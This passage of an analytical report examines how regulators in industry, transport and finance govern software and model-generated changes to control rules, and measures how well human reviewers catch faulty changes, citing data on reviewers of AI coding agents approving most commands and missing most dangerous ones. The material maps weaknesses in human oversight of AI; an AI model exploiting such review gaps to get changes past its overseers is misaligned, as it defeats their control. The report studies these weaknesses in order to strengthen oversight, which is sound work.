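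The manufacturer must have an update management system that the authorities have assessed. For each update, it determines and records whether the new software affects any system covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official acceptance of the model for sale. If the update affects the approved characteristics, the manufacturer goes back to the approval authority before releasing it. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release it based on its own assessment. For example, the manufacturer could normally release a new map colour itself, but might well have to take a new braking threshold to the authority.

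Regulation 156 is unusually explicit about reversal. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The requirement protects a driver whose car loses its connection halfway through an installation, but it doesn't cover an update that installs correctly and makes the car brake too late. The manufacturer has to notice such a fault and send another update.

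The regulation applies the same test to a braking threshold whether an engineer chose it or a retrained model produced it. Its wording fits learning inside the vehicle less well, because it defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, and a car that adjusted its own model while driving would receive no package. A manufacturer might argue that the learning was part of the approved design, and the authority would then have to decide how much self-adjustment it had approved.

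In June 2026 the forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicles from cars to buses and lorries. It is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and governments have six months from the notification that followed to object (United Nations, 2026).

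GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel text that sets out the evidence regulators expect. The manufacturer needs a safety management system and must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can perform the whole task of driving safely, and then monitor and report on the vehicles after release. Each new version of the driving software raises the question of how much of this evidence remains valid. That question was still unresolved in May 2026, when a working paper, also on GlobalAutoRegs, listed "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects for further work.

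### What the triggers depend on

| Regime | What triggers prior review | Who decides | Evidence or test beforehand | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants, OSHA 1910.119(l) | Any change to technology, equipment or procedures, except a replacement in kind | Employer | Technical basis and safety effects; no set test | Not mentioned |
| US grid, CIP-010-4 | A departure from the recorded baseline | Grid company | Check of security controls; prior test for the highest-impact systems where feasible | No special rule |
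| EU medicines, GMP Annex 11 and draft Annex 22 | Any change to the computerised system | Manufacturer | Under the draft, a new test or a reason for omitting it | Draft excludes models that adapt in use from critical applications |
| US nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.59 | A change to the licence's operating limits, or an effect that meets one of eight criteria | Owner screens; NRC approves amendments | Written evaluation | Not mentioned |
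| Aircraft, EASA | An appreciable effect on airworthiness makes the change major | EASA, or an approved design organisation for minor changes | Proof that the design still meets the requirements | Proposals only |
| Road vehicles, UN Regulation 156 | An effect on type-approved characteristics | Manufacturer screens; authority approves | Recorded assessment of the update's effects | No special rule |

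None of these triggers depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the change. Of these, the draft Annex 22 comes closest, but it depends on whether the model keeps changing in use, and a static model may have been trained by the same methods. The December 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology is closer to singling out machine authorship, but it is voluntary.

For nuclear plants, aircraft and road vehicles, whether a change needs the regulator's review depends mostly on its expected effect, so harmless changes can go ahead without it. In chemical plants, on the grid and in medicine factories, altering certain kinds of things triggers a review, and the size of the effect matters only once the review has begun.

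A trigger based on what has changed is easy to apply. Software can compare two files and detect that a closing level has changed, without judging whether the change is dangerous. However, trivial changes also trigger reviews, so there will be many of them unless the company can rely on a range it has already assessed.

A trigger based on effect keeps the number of formal approvals down, but someone has to predict a change's effect to know whether the trigger applies. In a nuclear plant, this prediction is already a written evaluation, so even a change that needs no NRC approval has had a kind of review. But if the model that proposed a closing level of 95% also predicted the effect, it would use data from the same quiet weeks, and its prediction would not trigger a review. Like approval by a person, an effect-based trigger can work for machine-generated changes only if the judgement rests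 on evidence the model did not use.

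## Which changes need prior review in finance

Trading algorithms send orders within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve each one, so financial regulators have had to decide what a person should approve instead. The European Union requires someone to authorise each trading algorithm and every substantial update to it. US trading rules focus on the limits every order must meet, while US guidance for banks largely lets each bank decide what needs approval.

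### Trading algorithms in the European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) governs investment firms that trade by algorithm. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, which defines trading as algorithmic if a computer automatically determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) explains in a briefing for national regulators that such trading is still algorithmic, and so still subject to the rules, even if a trader has to authorise each order before it goes out.

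A firm needs a clear method for developing and testing an algorithm that places orders before it deploys or substantially updates the algorithm. The method must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off if necessary. The firm runs these tests in an environment separate from live trading. It also checks that the algorithm communicates correctly with the exchange's systems.

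A person designated by senior management then authorises the deployment or update. The regulator does not approve it. For every material change to its trading software, the firm must record when the change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

This record assumes that a person made the change. If a model retrains itself overnight, the regulation does not settle whether the firm should name the engineer who scheduled the retraining or the manager responsible for the model. It is clearer that a designated person must authorise a substantial update, whether a person or a machine produced it.

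Before deployment, the firm also sets limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. Under the regulation's preamble, the firm should set cautious limits and monitor the algorithm more closely at first, even if the algorithm has already worked well on another venue. This resembles a canary release, except that the firm restricts how much the algorithm can trade instead of how many machines run it.

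Other controls check every order while the algorithm is in use. Price collars block orders priced outside a set range, and other limits cap the value and size of orders and the number of messages. A throttle counts how often a strategy has repeated itself and disables the system after a preset number of executions. The system stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

The trader in charge and independent risk staff must both monitor the algorithm in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. An algorithm that sends 200 orders a second, each worth up to €50,000, could send €50 million of orders before anyone sees the alert. Only an automatic limit on the total value of orders can stop it sooner.

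The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Cancelling them moves the firm towards a safe state but does not reverse completed trades, so the firm may still hold shares it never meant to buy. The regulation therefore requires plans for managing such positions after a shutdown.

Each year, the firm's risk managers validate its algorithms and controls and write a report that senior management must approve. The annual stress tests use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

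### When a trading model retrains itself

The regulation does not define a "substantial update". ESMA's briefing, published on 26 February 2026, treats it as the same as a material change and defines both as "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm, system or strategy. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component, changing a threshold or alert trigger, and replacing a data feed.

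Under this definition, almost any retraining is a substantial update, because retraining is usually meant to change a model's behaviour. A firm that retrained its model every night would have to test the new version and have a designated person authorise it before trading began. But ESMA describes its examples only as cases in which it would be good practice to *consider* testing again. ESMA also said when it published the briefing that it is non-binding.

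A firm might therefore argue that routine retraining is not substantial. This is reasonable if the firm has replayed past market data through the old and new models and found that they trade almost identically, but weak if its only evidence is that the training code is unchanged, because the same code can produce a very different model from new data. The briefing contains no equivalent of the FDA's predetermined change control plan, which would let a firm and its regulator settle the question in advance.

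ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If each night's retraining made a model's orders 2% larger, they would be about 49% larger after 20 trading days. As with the tank's closing level, the firm needs to compare each version with the last authorised one.

The briefing is strictest about the limits on orders. It draws on a review of these controls after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. ESMA lets traders override a soft block, which warns them about an order. They may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the block's settings. Risk and compliance staff should take part whenever those settings are revised.

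Limits on individual orders are not enough either. Suppose a trader wants to sell 100,000 shares but types 1,000,000, and an algorithm splits the sale into 1,000 orders of 1,000 shares. A limit of 5,000 shares per order would let all of them through. ESMA therefore also expects firms to limit the original order and the running total.

Software can also change the limits meant to contain machine-generated changes. ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to measure the effect of their orders on the market during the day and update the limits accordingly. Letting software make these updates is hard to reconcile with ESMA's advice that risk and compliance staff take part in every revision of a hard block. To resolve this, those staff could set a fixed outer limit and let software adjust a tighter one within it.

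Neither MiFID II nor the 2017 regulation specifically addresses AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk. But the 2017 regulation requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how a firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable, which may be difficult for a firm that uses a large neural network.

### Trading algorithms in the United States

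US rules focus more on orders than on the algorithms that generate them. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give customers such access. Their controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. Brokers must keep control of these limits and review them at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify each year that the limits comply with the rule. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, a broker that had sent a large number of unintended orders after a faulty software release in 2012.

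Rule 15c3-5 does not require anyone to authorise a particular update to an algorithm, so a retrained model could start trading the next morning as long as its orders passed through adequate controls. These controls would catch an order a hundred times too large but might miss a model that loses a little money on every trade, because each order would look normal. The EU's pre-release tests are more likely to find that fault.

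The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, recommends in Regulatory Notice 15-09 (2015) that firms review and track new trading code and material changes to existing code, test them before live trading, and be able to switch an algorithm off quickly. These practices are suggestions, and the notice does not require a signature on every change.

FINRA also requires the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. A learned model cannot register, so if it significantly rewrites a strategy, the firm presumably still needs a registered person responsible for the modification.

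### What replaced the bank guidance of 2011

Banks use models to price loans, estimate losses and detect fraud. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risks of these models. It is usually called SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter. It asked banks to have models validated by people with some independence from those who developed and used them. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

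On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what else they withdrew, including a 2021 statement on models banks use against money laundering. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It creates no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

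The agencies kept the older idea of "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically. They need relevant skills, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to have the model changed. However, the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how a bank organises its risk management. A separate validation department can help a bank show independence, but the guidance does not require one.

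Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank uses a model sooner because of an urgent business need, the agencies suggest telling the relevant people about its limitations, and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank facing a new kind of fraud could therefore start using a detection model before validation is complete.

The guidance sets no fixed timetable or list of events for revalidating a model. How often a bank revalidates depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. If performance moves meaningfully away from what the bank expected, the bank would generally consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. Using a model for a new purpose may call for further analysis, and monitoring should account for changes in customers, products and markets. If a credit model retrains every week, the bank has to decide in its own policy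 whether to validate each version or only check its results.

### A gap for generative AI

The 2026 guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use.

Under these exclusions, it can matter who or what wrote a change, which was not true of any of the triggers in industry, energy and transport. Suppose a bank flags every payment above $20,000. If a compliance officer chose that number from experience, the rule probably falls outside the guidance. If the number came from a statistical model, the guidance arguably applies, because statistical theory underlies the design. If it came from a language model, the language model is outside the guidance and the resulting fixed rule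 may be too. The same number could therefore get more or less scrutiny depending on its source, even though the bank would miss the same payments in each case.

The agencies expect a bank's wider risk management to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. In June 2026, examiners were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, and asking banks whether they had "kill switches", according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were asking banks what limits they put on AI agents and how they monitored and approved the agents' actions, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

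On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says the framework covers human approval for consequential decisions, records that let a bank reconstruct significant AI actions, and procedures for suspending a system or reversing harmful actions. It imposes no new requirements. A bank could reasonably treat a change to a fraud rule as consequential, because one new threshold affects every later payment.

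### Rules that flag suspicious payments

New York has a binding rule on such thresholds, which applies whether a person or a machine sets them. Part 504 of the state financial regulator's rules took effect in 2017 and covers state-regulated banks and money transmitters. They must monitor transactions for possible money laundering and test their monitoring programme before and after they put it into use. They must also document the patterns they look for and the thresholds and assumptions behind them, and keep checking that these remain relevant.

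Part 504 also requires a procedure to ensure that the institution defines, controls, reports and audits each change to the programme. Every year the board or a senior officer confirms to the state that the programme complies. The state does not approve individual thresholds, so the institution decides who signs off on them, as under OSHA's rule for chemical plants.

The EU's trading regulation has a similar provision for software that looks for market manipulation. Firms must review the software and its parameters at least once a year, including how well it limits false alarms and missed cases. Missed cases are much harder to measure because investigators may never hear of them, while they see every false alarm.

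### Raising an alert threshold

Suppose a New York bank's software creates an alert whenever a customer sends more than $20,000 in a week to new payees abroad. Investigators examine each alert and report suspicious cases to the authorities. A model trained on their decisions proposes raising the threshold to $30,000 to reduce false alarms. These figures are invented.

The bank begins with a back-test, which applies the proposed threshold to past cases. Last year's alerts divide as follows:

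| Weekly total sent | Alerts | Cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 to $25,000 | 2,700 | 6 |
| $25,000 to $30,000 | 900 | 6 |
| Over $30,000 | 2,400 | 168 |

With a threshold of $30,000, the bank would have had 2,400 alerts instead of 6,000 and would have missed 12 of its 180 reported cases. If each alert takes 45 minutes to examine, the change would save 2,700 hours a year.

The back-test counts only cases that investigators recognised as suspicious at the time, and they may have missed some if they were in a hurry. The bank therefore takes a random sample of 300 of the 900 alerts just below the proposed threshold, between $25,000 and $30,000. Experienced investigators re-examine them without seeing the earlier decisions. They find nine suspicious cases, only two of which their colleagues had reported.

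If the rest of the band is similar, it contains about 27 suspicious cases instead of the six in the bank's records. The sample is small, so the true number could be between about 12 and 50, but even the low end is twice the recorded number. The model could not have detected this because it was trained on the same mistaken decisions.

The bank's head of financial crime compliance refuses the $30,000 threshold and asks for a test of $25,000. Investigators re-examine 900 of the 2,700 alerts between $20,000 and $25,000 and find two suspicious cases, both already reported. This suggests there are about six in the whole band, and probably no more than about 22. All six known cases had also triggered another of the bank's rules, so investigators would have seen them anyway.

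The head of compliance approves $25,000. Alerts fall by 45%, to 3,300 a year, which saves 2,025 hours annually. The two samples took 900 hours, which the change recovers in less than six months.

The bank's record gives the old and new thresholds, the version of the model that proposed the change, the dates of the data, and the results of the back-test and both samples. It also states why $30,000 was refused, who approved the change, and when. After release, a tester runs dummy payments of $24,900 and $25,100 through the system to confirm that only the second creates an alert.

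The bank should keep sampling payments below the new threshold. Investigators will record few suspicious cases in a range where this rule no longer creates alerts, so a model retrained on their records could keep proposing higher thresholds. Criminals may also discover that payments of $24,000 go unnoticed and start sending them every week. The back-test could not have revealed this, because last year such payments still caused alerts.

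A lower threshold would still flag every payment the old rule caught, but it could create more alerts than investigators can examine. The bank might therefore let the model lower the threshold within a set range during a wave of fraud, with a cap on extra alerts, but require a person to approve any increase in the threshold.

### Acting within a rule and changing the rule

In trading and payment monitoring, people authorise the algorithm and its limits, and the algorithm then acts within those limits without further approval. Because people still authorise the limits, this is a weaker precedent for automatic rule changes than it first appears.

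Orders have to be fast because a price may last only milliseconds, but a retrained model can usually wait a few hours while the previous version continues to trade. EU rules reflect this difference by requiring approval for substantial updates to an algorithm but not for individual orders.

If the market has changed so much that the previous version is also dangerous, the firm can stop the algorithm while someone reviews the new version. The firm loses any profit the algorithm might have made in the meantime, and it may still have to manage the positions it already holds.

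## Whether human reviewers catch faulty changes

Most of the rules for industry and finance require a human decision before a change takes effect. The protection this gives depends on how many faulty changes the reviewer stops. To measure that, a researcher must know about all the faulty changes, including those the reviewer missed. An approval rate is not enough, because a reviewer who approves 95% of proposals may be careless, or may be reviewing a set in which only 5% are faulty.

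### Change boards and incident rates

Many companies send important changes to their computer systems to a change advisory board, a committee that assesses and authorises them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, asked 23 firms for figures on the changes they made in 2019. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* (2021) reports that the boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board rejected none that year.

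Firms call a change "major" if they consider it high-risk or high-impact. The firms in the sample deployed nearly 68,000 major changes, and 3.8% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Major changes were riskier to begin with and might have failed more often without a board, so the higher rate does not show that the boards were useless. Only 1.5% of emergency changes, which go through a faster review, caused a new incident. As the FCA points out, an emergency change often repairs a system that already has an open incident, so staff may not record a second one. The low rate is therefore not good evidence for lighter review.

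The workload is another reason to doubt that review boards catch faulty changes. The average firm made about 3,000 major changes in the year, or 12 every working day, which is too many high-risk changes for any committee to study in depth. The FCA suggests that many boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. However, firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents per change, as did firms that made smaller, more frequent releases.

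DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), which surveyed software teams, also found that formal approval was not associated with a lower rate of failed changes. Respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, but DORA's measure of performance includes speed, so any process that makes changes wait will lower the score. A 2018 book, also called *Accelerate*, concluded from earlier surveys that approval by an outside body is worse than no approval process at all (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

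The surveys cannot support so strong a claim. Organisations with fragile systems and a history of outages are more likely to set up boards, which could hide any good the boards do. DORA itself recommends review by colleagues during development, together with automated tests, so it objects only to distant committees. The FCA's and DORA's findings are correlations from a time when people wrote nearly all changes.

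In DORA's 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption went with an estimated 7.2% rise in delivery instability (how often changes fail or need unplanned repair) and a 1.5% fall in throughput. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), greater AI adoption went with higher throughput but still with more instability. These figures are self-reported and don't show whether AI produced worse changes or just more of them than reviewers could handle. The 2025 survey also provides little evidence about changes that no person wrote, because 61% of respondents had never let AI work in the background with little supervision.

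### Automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output over other available evidence, long before language models existed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flight task monitored gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges responded to 97% of them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

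Reliability can make the problem worse. In an earlier experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people supervise an automatic engine monitor while they also steered and managed fuel. They missed more of the monitor's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. People who only had to watch the monitor noticed almost all of the failures.

These were short laboratory tasks in which people reacted to live events. Someone reviewing a proposed control rule usually has more time and can do a calculation, so the error rates do not apply directly. But an operator who reviews new setpoints between other duties is in a similar position to the busy group, and people tend to stop checking a model that is usually right. If a model has proposed 200 sensible closing levels for the invented tank, the operator will probably pay less attention to the 201st,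 which may be a faulty value such as 95%.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

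The objection holds even if reviewers catch many of the faults. Suppose a plant would normally refuse a model whose proposals are faulty 10% of the time, but installs it because an operator will check each one. If the operator catches 60% of the faulty proposals, 4% of all proposals are faulty and get through. Using a model with a 2% fault rate and no reviewer would have resulted in half as many faulty changes.

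One reply is that Green's cases differ from control rules. An official who reviews an algorithm's recommendation about a person may never find out what the right decision was, but an engineer can calculate the peak level in a tank. Another reply is that the mistake is accepting a weak model because a person will review its output, which an organisation can avoid by requiring the model to pass the same tests with or without review. Green proposes a similar remedy. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. For control rules, a company could then not count a reviewer as a safeguard until it had measured how many faults that reviewer catches.

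### People reviewing AI agents

The most direct recent measurements come from software development, where people now spend much of the day reviewing the work of AI coding agents. These agents are language models that can edit files and run commands. Until August 2026, Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, asked all users for permission before doing either by default. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

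Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure has the same weakness as the boards' 90%. Anthropic also tested people on commands it knew to be dangerous. The human testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, the software blog Hyrax reports. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat.

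Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default on four of its subscription plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. Testers may also take less care than people whose own files are at risk. A fair comparison would also need the share of harmless commands each side blocked, because software that blocked everything would score 100%. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% occurred among the human reviewers alone, and it is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

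The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve single requests by reflex. This is plausible, but people may also reject a plan because they want something else.

Developers' own accounts fit these figures. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so knowing the danger does not seem to be enough to make developers look closely. The developers were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, and they are not a representative sample.

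*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds the reasons practitioners gave for abandoning review: time pressure, fatigue, and more information than they could take in. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of them among the 80, the request contained too little information for careful reading to have helped. For example, a request to run a setup script gives the script's name but not the commands inside it. The equivalent for the tank would be a request to "apply optimiser settings, version 212". The reports show how review fails but not how often, since nobody files a report when a reviewer stops a bad command.

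Evidence on code is more mixed. Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can discuss before someone merges it into the main program. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests are merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for pull requests that did show signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

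Other projects do skip review, although *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the typical project merges almost nothing without it. Among projects that do merge unreviewed changes, no one reviewed 69% of agents' pull requests for tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. Developers seem to save their attention for changes they consider risky. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a more worrying pattern in open-source projects. Most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review, and contributors who did not own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

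Reviewers may also judge a change by who submitted it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most to whether a change was merged, for both people and agents. A colleague's record is a reasonable guide to the quality of their next change, but a poorer one when they have only forwarded a model's work.

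All these studies of pull requests record whether someone reviewed, commented on or merged a change, but not how many faults the reviewers found or missed.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

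The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

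The usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

The merge and revert rates do not show that review quality held up. A more lenient reviewer merges more changes. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best repair. With people reading less of the code, faults may go unnoticed for longer. By the time someone finds one, later code may depend on the faulty change, and the developer will write a correction instead of reverting it. He and his colleagues add that these measures miss incidents and code becoming harder to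 maintain, and that the company may have applied its "created by AI" label more often to safer changes.

A percentage can also look better because volume has grown. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's total output was 1.8 times higher and reverts were 1.4 times higher. The share of reverts therefore fell, but the number of reverts, which is what affects customers, rose.

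The results could also support the permissive view of review. If quality held while written human review nearly halved, the lost reviews had probably been catching little, or the automated reviewers caught just as much. The company's data cannot distinguish these explanations from an undetected decline in quality. Its reviewers were still paying attention to AI-written changes. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, those written by AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

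### What a review queue lets through

Suppose a plant's models propose 200 changes a week and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each. The reviews take about 33 hours a week, which is nearly a full-time job. If 2% of the proposals are faulty, there are four faulty changes a week. A reviewer who catches 60% of them stops 2.4 a week on average, and the other 1.6 take effect, which adds up to about 83 a year.

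The 60% catch rate is an assumption, and it is well above the 13.6% found in Anthropic's test. At 13.6%, three or four of the week's four faults would pass review. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the changes control. At a traffic light, the missed faults may cause a few longer queues, but a plant with toxic tanks could not accept even one missed fault a week.

Doubling the number of proposals without hiring anyone would leave the reviewer five minutes for each. The plant would then receive eight faults a week, and the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of them, so the number that pass would more than double.

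### What improves detection

Reviewers can spend longer on each change if they have fewer to review. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake and recommends flagging high-risk ones early for extra scrutiny. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings for requests whose consequences are hard to reverse.

The gain depends on how many of the faulty changes the ranking places near the top. Suppose the plant's software picks out the 50 riskiest of the 200 weekly proposals, and the reviewer spends 40 minutes on each instead of ten. The total is still 33 hours. If the extra time raises detection to 80% and all four faults are among the 50, only 0.8 a week get through. But if one fault is among the 150 that nobody reads, it gets through along with 20% of the other three, for a total of 1.6 a week, which is no better than before. The ranking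 should not come from the model that proposed the changes, because that model would rate its own mistakes as low-risk.

Planted faults address a different weakness, which is that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports therefore insert false images of weapons into the pictures that baggage screeners see. A plant could similarly add deliberately faulty proposals to the review queue, provided that its release software blocks them even if the reviewer approves them.

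Planting faults also makes it possible to measure the detection rate, which can't be calculated from approval figures. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted faults, the true rate is probably between about 46% and 73%. At two planted faults a week, reaching 50 takes almost six months. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, so a reviewer who is good at spotting absurd numbers may still miss a wrong but plausible one. The evidence from airports also concerns visual search, which is a different task from reading a control program.

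A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If each independently misses 40% of faults, both miss the same fault only 16% of the time, and the plant's missed faults fall from 1.6 a week to about 0.6. The second review takes another 33 hours a week. Independence is hard to achieve, though. When Skitka and colleagues repeated their flight experiments with crews of two, the crews made about as many automation errors as people working alone. Two reviewers who read the same summary from the model, or the same outdated notes as in the Amazon incident, will tend to miss the same faults. The second reviewer should start from different evidence, such as the valve's maintenance record, and give an opinion before seeing the first reviewer's.

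Explanations are the least dependable aid. They can show a reviewer that a model relied on the wrong data, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations on tasks such as judging the tone of product reviews and found that they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Even a true explanation can mislead. "Closing at 95% caused no overflow in 400 recorded fillings" would reassure most people, but a list of the conditions missing from those fillings, starting with full inflow, would be more useful to the tank's reviewer.

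### Responsibility without detection

Review can be useful for reasons other than catching mistakes. DORA notes that many regulations require segregation of duties, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change so that no one person controls the whole process. This mainly guards against abuse. A bank employee who wanted to help a money launderer by raising an alert threshold would need an accomplice or a careless approver, which may deter the employee even if the approver rarely spots honest errors.

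Machine-generated changes complicate this protection. The model is named as the author, but whoever chooses its training data or objective can influence every threshold it proposes. If that person also approves the proposals, one person is in control despite the bank's second signature. The separation therefore has to cover the people who configure the model as well as those who release its output.

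An organisation that treats a signature as proof that someone inspected a change will overestimate how safe it is. If it needs only accountability for routine changes, a manager can sign for each week's batch, and the reviewer can spend most of those 33 hours on the few changes that could do serious harm.

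## What validation before release can show

If reviewers can study only a few changes closely, tests have to catch most of the faults in the rest. Compiling a program shows whether a controller can run it. A simulation shows what the program would do to a model of the plant in the situations testers choose, while a formal proof covers every situation the model allows. The best evidence on these methods comes from control code written by language models, because researchers have tested it with most of them.

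### Compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions for the controller and rejects any program that breaks the rules of the language. For the invented tank, it would reject a program that misspelt the name of a valve but accept a closing level of 90%, 95% or 950%, because all three are valid numbers.

Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM4PLC* that leading models of the time, including GPT-4, failed to produce valid programs for industrial controllers. In their system, a model drafts a design and writes the code. The system then runs a syntax check and a formal check, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. An engineer can intervene during the process. The rate of successful generation rose from 47% to 72%, and experts' rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10.

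*AutoPLC* (2024) reported that more than 90% of its programs compiled on two commercial platforms. For Claude 3.5, a general-purpose model, the rates were 27% on one platform and 58% on the other. The platforms use different variants of the same language, so the fact that a program compiles on one make of controller is weak evidence that it will compile on another.

Compilers also reject good programs. In *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one compiler rejected 31 of the paper's own 100 reference programs because of how they converted or mixed number types. Rewriting those expressions made all 31 compile. A plant that counts rejections as faults will therefore overestimate how often its model goes wrong.

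Luna Rueda and colleagues use similar checks in their workflow for designing a gas preheater's controls. After each step, software checks that the new file has valid syntax and provides the functions that later steps need. They acknowledge that this "does not guarantee semantic correctness", meaning the code may run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

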